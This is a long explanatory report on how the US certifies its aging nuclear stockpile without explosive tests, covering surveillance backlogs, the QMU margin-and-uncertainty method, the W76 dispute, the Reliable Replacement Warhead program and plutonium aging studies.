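GAO recommended detailed written plans for catching up and marked the recommendation as implemented after the Energy Department responded in January 1997. The backlogs continued, and in September 2005, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General, laboratory tests were behind schedule for seven of the nine types and flight tests for six. Crews had done only 13 of 36 planned laboratory tests on the W62 missile warhead. The causes included unfinished safety studies, poor work by a contractor and a security shutdown in 2004, after which one site took six to seven months to resume full operations.

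In 2007 NNSA shifted from laboratory tests of whole weapons towards evaluations of components and materials. The new evaluations came more slowly than planned while the old tests declined, which left gaps in the data. Fernandez quotes a 2009 warning from JASON that surveillance was "becoming inadequate". The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Stockpile Surveillance Program* (2012) found that NNSA had responded by increasing funding and laboratory tests. But between 2013 and 2015 Sandia's laboratory completed only 88 of its 107 planned tests and met its target for only four of eight types, mainly because equipment broke down.

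### Warheads that fall short of their requirements

In 2022 NNSA wrote in NNSA's *Stockpile Surveillance and Assessment* (2022) that for 25 years the laboratory directors had certified the stockpile as "safe, secure, and effective". This does not mean that every warhead meets every requirement. When a laboratory releases a warhead type to the military, it lists any "exceptions", where the weapon does not meet a requirement. It also lists "limitations", which significantly affect how crews can handle or use the weapon but do not break a requirement. In March 2023 GAO counted 90 across the stockpile:

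| Category | Exceptions | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30 | 0 |
| Operational considerations | 9 | 13 |
| Reliability | 10 | 5 |
| Performance (yield) | 8 | 5 |
| Compatibility with aircraft | 2 | 4 |
| How often crews must replace short-lived parts | 1 | 3 |

GAO counted 52 limitations in 2012, but NNSA has since changed its definitions, so the rise does not show that the warheads got worse.

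The safety exceptions concern the one-in-a-million and one-in-a-billion limits. In some abnormal conditions a weapon does not meet the limit, and in others the laboratories "lack the technical basis" to assert that it does. All the weapons share one exception, for a particular combination of abnormal conditions. The total may include it once per weapon, so 30 exceptions may not be 30 different faults.

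Officials told GAO that none of the 90 was serious enough to remove a weapon from the stockpile. The military has responded to some by changing how crews store, move and maintain weapons. It accepted others, including the one that all the weapons share, because it considered the conditions unlikely to occur. That judgment may be sound, but it depends on an estimate of how likely a rare accident is, which cannot come from inspecting warheads.

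Refurbishment should remove some of the exceptions, though a refurbished warhead can also come with new ones. NNSA expects the new version of the W80 to resolve most or all of the current version's exceptions. Officials weigh the risk of each exception against the cost of redesigning the weapon to remove it.

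## Calculating margins and uncertainties in place of a test

When inspectors find that a part has aged, or a factory makes a replacement slightly differently, the laboratories have to determine whether the warhead would still explode as intended. Until 1992 they could settle a hard case with an explosive test. In 2001 they began developing quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which compares a warhead's margin above failure with the uncertainty in that margin. In a January 2006 letter to GAO, NNSA called QMU the basis for the directors' recommendations in the annual assessment.

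QMU addressed a management problem as well as a scientific one. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a JASON review for NNSA (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), reports that in the years after testing ended, many people saw the laboratories' research as "a giant sandbox" with little connection to the stockpile. Officials wanted to know which experiments and calculations mattered to which warhead.

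### From a watch list to a ratio

*National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006) sets out the method for both design laboratories. Bruce Goodwin ran weapons work at Livermore, and Raymond Juzaitis ran weapons physics at Los Alamos. They first issued the paper in 2003.

A group of experts goes through each step of the explosion and draws up a "watch list" of credible ways the warhead could fail. For each item, they choose a quantity they can measure or calculate, such as the yield of the primary, and estimate the threshold at which that step would fail. The margin, M, is the distance between the threshold and the value they expect. The uncertainty, U, covers both the expected value and the threshold. Goodwin and Juzaitis call M/U the confidence ratio. They require it to be greater than one for every item and say that confidence depends on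 its "significantly exceeding" one.

Some quantities have an upper limit as well as a lower one, and the range between them is called a performance gate. Los Alamos starts from the sequence of events in the explosion and puts a gate at each critical point. Livermore starts from things that could go wrong, such as corroded metal, cracked explosive or a redesigned detonator, and works out which quantities each would affect.

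Thresholds matter because a warhead can fail abruptly rather than weaken smoothly. In ordinary error analysis, a small error δx in an input changes the result R by about (∂R/∂x) × δx, the slope of the curve times the error. This works only where the curve is nearly straight. Eardley and colleagues compare a warhead to a petrol engine. Once the fuel in a cylinder ignites, the energy released hardly depends on the strength of the spark, but if the spark is slightly too weak, the fuel does not ignite and releases no energy. They call this steep drop a "cliff". Near a cliff, engineers can learn almost nothing from the slope measured during normal running, so they need to know how far away the edge is.

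Congress requested an evaluation of QMU in 2006, and a National Academies committee finished it in 2008. The *Overview* from that evaluation gives a simple example in which a detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin (M) is 50 volts, the uncertainty (U) is 15 volts, and the ratio of M to U is 3.3. Engineers can check every number in this example on a bench. The *Overview* notes that adding the two uncertainties may not be valid in a more complex system.

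### One set of data, several verdicts

Suppose a hypothetical gate has a threshold of 10 and a best estimate of 14, in arbitrary units, so the margin M is 4. The uncertainty has three sources: how well the simulation code models this stage (1.5), a material property that scientists inferred with the same code (1.5), and the position of the threshold (1.0).

If all three errors could be at their worst in the same direction, the uncertainties add up to 4.0. If they are independent, they will partly cancel, and the usual rule is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, √(1.5² + 1.5² + 1.0²), which is about 2.3. The first two errors may instead have a common cause, since both depend on the same code. In that case, those two add up to 3.0, and only the threshold error is independent.

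| Assumption about the errors | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|
| All three at their worst together | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| First two share a cause, third independent | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| All three independent | 2.3 | 1.7 |

With a pass mark of one, the device is borderline in the first row and passes in the third, although the measurements are the same. Choosing between the rows means making a claim about physics, which is hard to check when nobody can explode the device.

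The laboratories had not agreed on this choice when GAO reviewed QMU in 2006. Goodwin and Juzaitis had divided the margin by the "sum" of the uncertainties, but GAO found that Livermore and Los Alamos were pursuing different ways of calculating and combining them. Livermore officials showed GAO how they had combined uncertainties for the W80 cruise missile warhead, and said that their approach had limited scientific support. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate a single ratio for each gate of the W76, a submarine missile warhead, partly because the military might think the method was more formal than it was. This concern was sensible because a ratio of 1.7 looks like a measurement even when it depends on an assumption about whether the uncertainties are independent.

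They also differed over what U meant. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* reports that in the 2007 annual assessment Livermore quoted uncertainties at one standard deviation and Los Alamos at two. If the figures in the invented example are single standard deviations, the third row's ratio of 1.7 becomes 0.85 by the Los Alamos convention, and the device fails. For the most important gate, the primary yield needed to drive the secondary, Livermore used a threshold corresponding to more than 90 percent of the total yield, and Los Alamos used one corresponding to more than 80 percent. Livermore's higher threshold would have lowered its ratios, while its narrower uncertainty would have raised them, so nobody could compare two warheads by their ratios alone.

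GAO also pointed out that Goodwin and Juzaitis had never said how much larger than the uncertainty, U, a margin must be to count as "significantly" larger. The ratio needed depends on how often large errors occur. If errors follow a bell curve, a margin 1.7 times U leaves about one chance in 23 of falling below the threshold when U is one standard deviation, and about one in 3,000 when U is two.

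Eardley and colleagues suggested a ratio of 2, which would give more than 99.8 percent assurance if errors follow a bell curve. They subtract U from the margin before dividing, so their 2 equals 3 in Goodwin and Juzaitis's terms. The National Academies committee later proposed a similar goal, "greater than 3 or so", for new designs. The invented device fails that standard in all three rows, so the method of combining errors matters less when the required ratio is this high.

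Even a ratio of 3 gives much less assurance if very large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts. If errors follow a Lorentzian distribution with half-width U, for example, the chance of falling below the threshold is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Eardley and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little data on the nuclear parts to establish the distribution, so scientists estimate it from simulations and judgment.

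A single ratio can also hide the difference between two kinds of doubt. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* describes a device that fails one time in ten because of careless manufacture. If two are used, the chance that at least one works rises to 99 percent. In a second scenario, every device is virtually identical, but scientists are only 90 percent sure of a constant of nature on which they all depend. Either all the devices work or none does, so using two leaves the chance of success at 90 percent. A military planner can deal with the first kind of doubt by assigning more warheads, but not with the second, which resembles a design flaw present in every warhead of a type.

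### Where the numbers come from

The most direct evidence comes from the old explosive tests. *How Archival Test Data Contribute to Certification* (Mortensen, Scott and Colgate, 2003) describes how crews lowered a rack of instruments into a deep hole with the device, and the instruments sent their signals to the surface before the explosion destroyed them. Some recorded how fast the chain reaction grew, which scientists have measured in every test since the first in 1945. Others imaged where neutrons came from or let scientists infer the temperature of the burning fuel. Afterwards, crews drilled into the debris for samples. Mortensen and colleagues call a simulation's ability to reproduce these records the "acid test" of understanding.

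Eardley and colleagues rate the archive less highly. They say that most instruments measured overall results, such as the yields of the two stages, and that there are often few data on a particular function in a particular type of weapon. The two accounts are compatible. Each test produced a lot of data, but most of the devices worked, and the National Academies committee reports that the laboratories rarely ran tests close to a threshold. The archive is therefore better evidence about the expected value than about the threshold. Eardley and colleagues thought that even new explosive tests would never provide enough data for confident statistics.

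Scientists study the earliest stage of the explosion in hydrodynamic tests, which use a harmless metal in place of plutonium. Mortensen and colleagues report that the laboratories have done hundreds to thousands of tests with high explosive, and describe two ways to track the metal as it implodes: electrified wires that short-circuit when the metal reaches them, and powerful X-rays that photograph its shape. These tests can show whether an aged explosive still drives the metal properly, but they stop at the point where the chain reaction would begin.

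Subcritical experiments use real plutonium. NNSA carried one out in a tunnel in Nevada in May 2024, its first since 2021. It is also building a large X-ray machine there, called Scorpius, to photograph plutonium in the last moments of an implosion. Even with Scorpius, no permitted experiment on a primary will include boosting, which the primary needs to reach full yield.

To study fusion, Livermore uses the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that heats and compresses a tiny capsule of fuel. In 2005 Eardley and colleagues advised against waiting for it, because the effort to achieve ignition by 2010 would leave little time for weapons work. The facility did not achieve ignition until December 2022, when a shot released more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to the target. In April 2025 another shot released 8.6 megajoules, about four times what the laser delivered. Scientists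 can now study burning fusion fuel in a laboratory, but 8.6 megajoules is roughly the energy of two kilograms of TNT, so they still have to extrapolate from a capsule to a warhead.

Computer codes connect all this evidence. In the years of testing, according to Goodwin and Juzaitis, the codes often contained "ad-hoc multipliers", numbers that designers adjusted until the results matched an experiment. These codes worked best for limited interpolation between tests. Better physics and faster computers were meant to replace the multipliers. According to GAO, NNSA spent $7.6 billion in 2005 dollars on six science programs from 2001 to 2005, nearly half of it on computing and simulation and about a third on laser fusion. Livermore's El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, can do more than 1.7 quintillion calculations a second.

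Scientists have begun to add machine learning to the codes. Brian Spears and colleagues at Livermore combined simulations, a neural network and data from earlier shots in a model that gave the December 2022 shot a better than 70 percent chance of ignition (*Predicting Fusion Ignition at the National Ignition Facility with Physics-Informed Deep Learning*, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory listed "Computational & AI Breakthroughs" among its critical outcomes for fiscal year 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at all three weapons laboratories.

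The ignition forecast is a useful precedent because Livermore fired the laser and checked the forecast against the result. A neural network trained on the output of a weapons code would run much faster than the code but would also reproduce the code's errors, and nobody could detonate a warhead to find them.

### What the reviewers asked for

When Eardley and colleagues looked at specific warheads in 2004, most of the failure modes the laboratories had identified had ratios between 2 and 10, but one component had an unsatisfactory ratio. The laboratory changed the design, which would raise that ratio to a high value and slightly reduce another. QMU is most useful in cases like this one, where managers used it to find a weak point among many strong ones and spent money on it.

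Engineers can raise a low ratio by increasing the margin, for example by adjusting the boost gas as JASON had advised in 1995, or scientists can raise it by reducing the uncertainty with more experiments and better codes. In the invented example, raising M from 4 to 6 would increase the ratio for independent errors from 1.7 to 2.6, while halving one of the two larger uncertainties would increase it only to 2.0. Yet Eardley and colleagues noticed that the laboratories' briefings spent far more time on reducing uncertainties than on increasing margins. They did not suggest a motive. Reducing uncertainty is the harder scientific problem, but it also brings the laboratories research funding, so officials have reason to ask whether a larger margin would be enough.

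The reviewers all supported the method but found it unfinished. In a 2004 "friendly review", NNSA's own science advisers saw no way, even in principle, to turn the separate margins and uncertainties into a probability that the whole nuclear package would work. Livermore and Los Alamos replied to GAO that they did not try to calculate one. They checked that each margin was larger than its uncertainty, which does not give an overall reliability figure even when all the ratios are good. For example, a warhead that had to pass ten independent gates, with a 99 percent chance at each, would have only about a 90 percent chance of passing them all.

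Eardley and colleagues found that people at NNSA and the laboratories held "differing and sometimes diverging views" of QMU. Managers saw it as a way to set priorities, while scientists disagreed about whether statistics were fundamental to it. Eardley's group asked the laboratories to write an authoritative definition, use a formal process to find every failure mode, apply QMU throughout the annual assessment, and put past test failures into a searchable database for training new designers.

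A year later GAO found the laboratories still divided. Livermore officials said that Sandia did not "do" QMU, because it could test its non-nuclear parts often enough to use ordinary statistics. Sandia officials answered that they could not afford that many tests, could not test parts in the conditions of a nuclear explosion at all, and had long used their own version of QMU. Sandia appears to have had the better argument, since a similar inability to test led the design laboratories to QMU. In 2006 Sandia published its own account, Pilch, Trucano and Helton's *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*.

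GAO also criticised how NNSA tracked its progress. NNSA had reported that QMU was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but an official told GAO that such percentages were "not very meaningful" and existed because the White House budget office wanted them.

GAO made five recommendations, including an agreed technical description of QMU and regular technical reviews. NNSA replied that it had already implemented QMU and that Livermore and Los Alamos had a "common enough" understanding to proceed. The National Academies committee's 2008 findings partly supported GAO's criticism. The laboratories were still using different definitions, none had finished its written guidance, and the committee had seen no organised attempt to compare their methods for estimating uncertainty. The committee still called QMU "sound and valuable" and saw some benefit in the laboratories trying different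 approaches.

GAO has since marked all five recommendations as implemented. NNSA issued a policy with common definitions for the three laboratories, included QMU goals in its long-term research plan, and arranged more outside reviews. These changes dealt with the confusion over terms but did less to help an outsider judge how far to trust a particular ratio. Schroeder, Hund and Kittinger wrote in a later Sandia paper, *The Need for Credibility Guidance for Analyses Quantifying Margin and Uncertainty*, that the guidance still lacked a consistent way to communicate a result's credibility.

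### Failures nobody thought to list

QMU gives a ratio only for a failure that someone has put on the watch list. For example, nobody had singled out cold as a danger before an early version of the W80 failed its cold test. A watch list drawn up the week before the test would probably have left out cold, and every ratio on it might have been excellent.

Goodwin and Juzaitis called such unknown failures the "most daunting" problem and expected a major surprise in the stockpile every few years. They proposed several kinds of reviewers, including red teams that could do their own work. In one refurbishment, people who had not designed the changes drew up the watch list. This arrangement helps catch failures that a design team would prefer not to consider, but it helps less with failures that nobody in the profession has imagined.

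Eardley and colleagues were impatient with the objection. They wrote that people could use unknown failures to block anything short of a return to explosive tests, and that designers by then understood almost everything about the weapons at least qualitatively. But they admitted that QMU could not rule out a missed failure mode. Explosive tests can miss faults too, since they reveal only those that occur under the conditions tested. But a test can reveal a problem that designers did not expect, as the W80's did, while a calculation for a known failure mode cannot.

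The National Academies committee warned that designers who concentrate on the ratios they calculate may weaken something they are not calculating. For example, a change that increases a primary's yield margin might make the warhead less safe if its explosive detonates at a single point. The committee also warned that blindly applying an incomplete version of QMU could hide a failure. In 2008 it judged that the list of gates was incomplete and that the laboratories had not fully applied QMU to some of the gates they had identified.

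### Codes tuned to old tests

Many of the numbers in QMU come from the codes, which scientists adjusted to fit past tests. The National Academies report that the laboratories used four adjustable "knobs" to stand in for processes they did not understand in detail. Users set the knobs to values that seemed reasonable and best matched a chosen set of data. The committee called these knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. If a code matches a test only because someone adjusted a knob until it did, the match is weak evidence that the code would be right about a different warhead.

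The laboratories estimate many uncertainties by running a code repeatedly with slightly different inputs and measuring how much the results change. The committee found this circular, because it uses an imperfect code to estimate the effects of the code's own imperfections. The runs also leave out errors that do not come from the inputs, such as those caused by missing physics or overly coarse calculations. In the examples the committee saw, scientists had treated every value in an input's range as equally likely and varied only a few inputs. Varying more inputs would almost certainly have widened the range of results. U was therefore more likely to be too small than too large.

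There are good replies to part of this objection. Hydrodynamic and subcritical experiments can check individual pieces of a code against new data. Livermore was also trying to explain the results of many different primaries with one model, which leaves much less freedom to adjust each answer. Understanding a process can also remove the need for a knob. Eardley and colleagues reported recent progress on one of the main knobs and urged the laboratories to reduce its uncertainty to less than about 5 percent.

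The best evidence for the codes would be a single set of models that reproduced the old tests without separate adjustments. NNSA planned to assess in 2010 and again in 2014 how close it was to this goal. The codes have improved greatly, but George Miller noted in 2025 that no single approach to simulation yet reproduces the whole test record.

There may also be a limit to prediction that no code can remove, because tiny differences at the start of a turbulent process can grow into large ones, as they do in the weather. Eardley and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how much this affects warheads, because the United States never ran a long series of identical tests. When a test gave an odd result, scientists could not tell whether they had misunderstood something or the same device would have behaved differently the next day.

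### Warheads that differ from the tested ones

Refurbished warheads are never exact copies of the devices that exploded in Nevada. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* concludes that, with a more mature version of QMU, the laboratories could in principle certify even a new design without a test if it was "close" enough to tested designs and had adequate margins. The committee preferred a design between two successful tests to one beyond them. It also wanted changes to move away from known cliffs, where a small change in the design sharply reduces performance.

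The committee points out that the United States used the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design, and that designers had predicted its yield to within a factor of two. But an error that large would be unacceptable today, and there is much less room for error in a modern two-stage warhead, which is built to give a high yield for its small size and weight.

In 2008, no laboratory had an accepted way to measure how close two warhead designs are. The committee suggested adapting statistical measures of distance, which would combine all the differences between two designs into one number. But any such measure can include only the differences that people know about and think worth recording. It would probably have put the production version of the W84 very close to the last development version, yet the known changes between them could not explain the production version's disappointing yield.

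The committee proposed checking any definition of "close enough" against past failures and their repairs. This is the right check, since a measure that would have approved the W84 or the W52 is too lenient. But there are few such cases, and a measure designed to detect all of them might still be poor at detecting the next one. Extra margin is more dependable protection because it also helps against errors that nobody has identified. The B83, a heavy bomb, had higher ratios than any US missile warhead because its designers did not need to save as much weight.

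### What designers know and cannot write down

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers from Los Alamos and Livermore. They concluded that much of the designers' skill was tacit, meaning that people learned it through practice and from colleagues and could not fully write it down. Better computers cannot solve the problem this raises, which is that the skill might be lost if a generation passed without anyone designing and testing weapons, even if every document survived.

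In *Weapon Certification*, Donald McCoy (2003) recalls that Los Alamos assigned him to his first nuclear test in early 1983. His job was to predict what the instruments would record, so he learned to use the codes while making predictions that would soon be tested against the explosion's results. Designers who joined after 1992 have never had that experience with a complete warhead.

QMU was partly an attempt to make experts state their reasoning in numbers that others could examine. Some designers told Eardley and colleagues that they feared QMU would displace expert judgment. Some senior designers worried that younger colleagues were relying on simulations instead of learning from the old test data, while some younger designers feared an endless search for "impossibly quantitative answers to ill-posed questions".

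QMU still depends on expert judgment. Experts decide which failures to list, where to set the thresholds, what ranges to give the inputs and how large a ratio is enough. The National Academies committee concluded that QMU could not become "a black box of mathematical formulas". QMU does make it easier to find where two experts disagree. If one thinks an uncertainty is 1.5 and another thinks it is 3, a reviewer can ask both for their evidence. The reviewer still needs the skill to judge their answers, which MacKenzie and Spinardi expected to fade. New designers can practise on hydrodynamic tests and laser shots and learn when their predictions are wrong, but these experiments cover only parts of the process.

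Eardley and colleagues thought that a member of Congress could reasonably ask the experts, "Why should we believe what you say?" NASA had once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000, and the true rate turned out to be between one and two in 100. To answer that question for the weapons laboratories, Eardley and colleagues proposed counting how often explosive tests had confounded their planners. From informal conversations with laboratory staff, they guessed that this had happened about 24 times in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 percent, which they considered acceptable.

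Eardley and colleagues thought the figure was probably too high for modern warheads, which designers had tested and analysed more carefully than earlier ones. It could also be too low as a guide to untested changes, because many of the tests used well-understood devices for other purposes. Among the designs that entered the stockpile between 1958 and 1987, by contrast, 7 percent had the most serious kinds of fault. They had not gone through the test records themselves, and suggested that a historian from outside the weapons program do so and publish the result.

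## Plutonium aging and the dispute over replacement warheads

In March 2004 four scientists, three of them former Los Alamos staff and one still working there, told officials in a secret meeting that the W76, the most numerous warhead in the US stockpile, might not work properly. Los Alamos and NNSA rejected the claim. Within a year, though, NNSA was considering the W76 for a new program to replace old designs with more dependable ones. The annual letters gave the laboratories an interest in reassuring the President, but the replacement program also gave them an interest in doubts about the old warheads.

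### The W76

The W76 is a warhead for submarine missiles. *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War* (Broad, 2005) reported that about 1,500 of the 5,000 warheads then active were W76s. Los Alamos developed it in the early 1970s to be small, light and powerful, and an unnamed nuclear scientist called it "the tightest design we had".

The leading dissenter was Richard Morse, a physicist who had led work on advanced weapon concepts at Los Alamos, left in 1976 and returned in 1996 to help review the W76. The warhead has a metal casing that must hold together for microseconds while energy from the primary reaches the secondary. Drawing on earlier research into laser fusion, Morse argued that the casing would probably fail and that the secondary would then not ignite. He said he was soon "disinvited" from the review.

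Everet Beckner, who ran NNSA's weapons programs, attended the 2004 meeting. Morse remembered it as "a verbal mud-wrestling match" in which officials would not be candid. Beckner left with "high confidence that this nuclear weapon is a good design" and said a joint review by Los Alamos and Livermore had also found it sound. Officials cited the warhead's record of explosive tests in Nevada.

Beckner also told Broad, "This is the one we worry about the most." In July 2004, days after New Mexico newspapers began reporting the dispute, the director of Los Alamos scheduled a secret symposium on the "technical challenges" of understanding such casings. None of this shows that Morse was right, because engineers can be confident in a warhead that worked when tested and still worry about it more than the others, especially if its design leaves little room for error.

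Lewis (2005), in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, pointed readers to two letters that followed the *Albuquerque Journal*'s coverage, one defending the warhead and one by Morse. Readers could compare the arguments but had almost no way to check them, because the number of W76 tests and their yields were secret.

People with access to the test record could have ruled out the strongest version of the claim fairly easily. The chance of five successful tests in a row is about 3 percent if a warhead fails half the time, but 59 percent if it fails one time in ten, so five successes would do little to rule out the lower failure rate. Morse had also found in the laser work that tiny variations in a casing could start the trouble, so the value of the tests depends heavily on how closely the tested units matched the roughly 3,400 production units. Livermore's part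 in the review is the most reassuring evidence, since its scientists had both the data and a rival's motive to find a fault.

Lewis thought Morse's claim made the W76 "the perfect excuse" for people who wanted to resume tests or design new warheads. Morse applauded the replacement program, but his preferences are not evidence about the casing. Some arms control advocates opposed both refurbishing and replacing the W76, and some argued that it did not really matter whether the warhead worked.

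### The case for a new design

Congress started the Reliable Replacement Warhead program in late 2004 with $9 million. The money came from a budget for new weapon concepts, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Reliable Replacement Warhead program* (2005). By law, the program was meant to improve "existing weapons and their components", but NNSA responded with a plan for a series of new warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead*. At an April 2005 hearing reported by the Arms Control Association, Senator Bill Nelson asked whether the program might be "just an excuse" to develop a new weapon and return to testing. Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, answered that the program would make tests less likely.

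Supporters also expected replacement warheads to be safer, more secure, and easier to manufacture, and to save money by allowing a smaller stockpile and fewer factories (United States Nuclear Strategy Forum, 2007). But the claim that existing warheads could not last indefinitely without tests rested on three premises.

**Each refurbishment takes a warhead a little further from the device tested in Nevada**, because factories cannot copy every old part exactly. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* calls this an "accretion of minor changes". The W76's refurbishment, for example, required a material known as Fogbank, which proved hard to make again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes GAO's finding that this problem led to $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year. In May 2009 the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported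 that the Energy Department had still not delivered a refurbished W76.

Critics object that many of these changes are avoidable or harmless. Refurbishment mostly replaces non-nuclear parts, which engineers can test, and crews can reinstall the old pit. GAO blamed the Fogbank delay largely on management and thought NNSA might have avoided it by following its own risk management plan. The delay shows that remaking an old material can be hard, but it doesn't show that doing so is impossible.

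NNSA argued that the accumulated changes would "inevitably" erode confidence. The disappointing yields of the altered W68 and W84 lend this some support, but "inevitably" is too strong. Designers can reject a change they do not understand or add margin to compensate for it, and better experiments can raise confidence while the warhead ages. The physicist Robert Nelson, in *If it Ain't Broke*, argued that the existing arsenal was already reliable. A new warhead is also a much bigger change than a new batch of cable, and the Carnegie Endowment (2007) pointed out that switching to designs without a test record could itself reduce confidence.

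**A new design with larger margins needs no test.** Cold War designers gave up margin to save weight, and a designer who could accept a heavier or less powerful warhead could restore some of it. In March 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's proposal over one from Los Alamos. According to Hafemeister, in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough for a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, Livermore's design was more cautious and had a test history, while the Los Alamos design was more creative and had none. The choice was sensible, but it also showed how much certification still depended on past explosive tests.

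JASON reviewed whether the laboratories could certify the new warhead with their existing tools and concluded that they could not, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*. The Federation itself objected that the Energy Department had decided on the warhead's features first, instead of asking what kind of warhead those tools could certify. The National Academies committee that studied QMU had been somewhat more hopeful, but only about designs close to tested ones.

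Nobody could promise that a new warhead would never be tested, either. Hafemeister notes that Congress and the administration had agreed not to test it before it entered the stockpile, but the agreement did not bind anyone after that. A later president who had retired the old warheads and then heard doubts about the new ones would be under pressure to test.

While NNSA made this case, the laboratory directors told the President every year that no test was necessary. The two positions are compatible, because the directors were assessing the present and NNSA was forecasting a gradual loss of confidence over decades. Still, the forecast came from institutions that would do the new work. Nelson warned that the program would shift the laboratories' main mission from maintaining warheads to designing them. One part of the forecast, the aging of plutonium, could be measured.

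### How plutonium ages

Most pits contain plutonium mixed with a little gallium, which keeps the metal in a form called the delta phase. *Pit Lifetime*, a JASON review by Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), explains how radioactive decay changes the metal.

The best-understood change is in composition. The main isotope, plutonium-239, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about 0.3 percent of it decays in a century. Plutonium-241, about half a percent of the alloy, has a half-life of 14.4 years, so about nine-tenths of it turns into americium within 50 years. Americium is worse at sustaining a chain reaction. If this were the only change, pits would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years, depending on the warhead's margin.

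Decay also damages the metal. When a plutonium-239 nucleus decays, it emits a particle that becomes a helium atom, and the rest of the nucleus recoils and knocks neighbouring atoms out of place. Many of them settle back, a process called annealing, but some damage remains and the helium collects in tiny bubbles.

Scientists first worried about void swelling, in which radiation opens cavities in a metal and makes it expand, as happens in nuclear reactors. Hemley and colleagues found no sign of it in old plutonium, and a good theoretical reason not to expect any. The atoms in the delta phase are arranged unusually openly, so disturbing them should tend to make the metal denser. Some of the metal could also change into a phase that takes up nearly 20 percent less volume, but this happens slowly and does little harm to the bulk of the metal.

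Strength was the main open question. Aged plutonium is stronger than new plutonium when a machine pulls it slowly. But a pit implodes extremely fast, and Hemley and colleagues did not know whether the slow measurements mattered for a warhead.

### A century in seven years

Nobody has a hundred-year-old sample of plutonium. To approximate one, the laboratories mixed ordinary plutonium with plutonium-238, which has a half-life of about 88 years and therefore decays roughly 275 times as fast as plutonium-239. A sample containing 5 percent plutonium-238 would decay about 15 times as fast as pure plutonium-239 (0.95 + 0.05 × 275 ≈ 14.7), so it would undergo a century's worth of decays in about seven years.

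The mixture speeds up the damage without speeding up the annealing to match. A sample with a century's worth of damage has had only seven years to heal, so it may look worse than a real old pit. The sample also runs hotter, which helps it heal faster, and its composition is different. The laboratories kept samples at several temperatures to try to balance damage against repair. Hemley and colleagues judged that density and strength changed similarly in naturally and artificially aged metal, but described the overall resemblance as qualitative.

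The laboratories also had evidence from the old explosive tests, which had used pits of various ages. Some of the measurements were accurate to between 1 and 3 percent. The analysis showed no aging that would harm a primary within a century, but no pit in those tests could have been more than 47 years old, so the finding for the second half of the century is extrapolated from the physics and from the artificially aged samples.

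### What a pit lifetime means

Under QMU, a warhead's margin must exceed the uncertainty about it. Hemley and colleagues define a pit's lifetime *T* as the time when the two become equal, M(T) = U(T), not as a specific age at which the pit fails. They assume that aging reduces the margin at a steady rate, which scientists know only approximately.

The following figures are hypothetical. In each row, aging reduces the margin by 0.01 units a year. The last column combines an uncertainty of 0.02 in that yearly rate with the starting uncertainty, treating the two as independent errors.

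| Starting margin | Starting uncertainty | Lifetime if the rate is known exactly | Lifetime if the rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 200 years | 107 years |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 100 years | 63 years |
| 2.2 | 2.0 | 20 years | 17 years |

The plutonium ages identically in all three rows. The third warhead has a short lifetime because its margin was small when it was new. Adding boost gas to raise that margin from 2.2 to 3.0 would extend the lifetime from 20 years to 100 without changing the pit. In the first row, more research could nearly double the estimated lifetime by measuring the aging rate more precisely. Hemley and colleagues concluded that plutonium aging was "secondary to the issue of managing margins".

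NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability*, released on 29 November 2006, reported the laboratories' estimate that most pits in most weapon types had minimum lifetimes of at least 85 years. JASON found that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. For the rest, the laboratories had proposed ways to add margin or were already carrying them out. Both figures are lower limits, though people often quote them as the age at which pits wear out.

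Los Alamos and Livermore stood to gain from a need for new pits, but their own estimates removed one of the main reasons for making them. This counts against the view that the laboratories always find whatever doubts will bring them funding, although they knew that JASON would check the work because Congress had required an independent review. Brooks now said that "other factors control the overall life expectancy" of warheads, including aging explosives and corrosion. Two days later NNSA announced that it would still go ahead with the replacement warhead.

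### The end of the program and the 2009 study

Opponents used the pit finding against the program. For fiscal year 2008, Congress barred NNSA from taking the new warhead beyond a study of its design and cost. Congress then refused further money, and the Obama administration ended the work in 2009.

That autumn JASON finished a study of life extension programs, the official name for refurbishments. Lewis (2009), in *JASON LEP Study*, published the unclassified summary and said that warhead replacement was dead, or "should be." JASON had found "no evidence" that changes from aging and refurbishment had increased the risk to certifying the warheads then deployed. The laboratories had already resolved some aging problems and could handle the others they had identified with methods similar to those already in use.

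This directly answered the second premise, at least for the changes made so far. But JASON was speaking only of "today's deployed" warheads, and a record of past changes can't show that every future change will be harmless. The summary also disclosed that the military had modified its requirements for some warheads to maintain certification. JASON attributed this to a better understanding of how the weapons had performed from the beginning, not to aging. Refurbishment could restore all but one of the major original requirements if officials wanted.

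JASON also thought that unstable programs, a perceived lack of importance and a worsening work environment were putting staff expertise at risk. Every option, including simple refurbishment, depended on that expertise.

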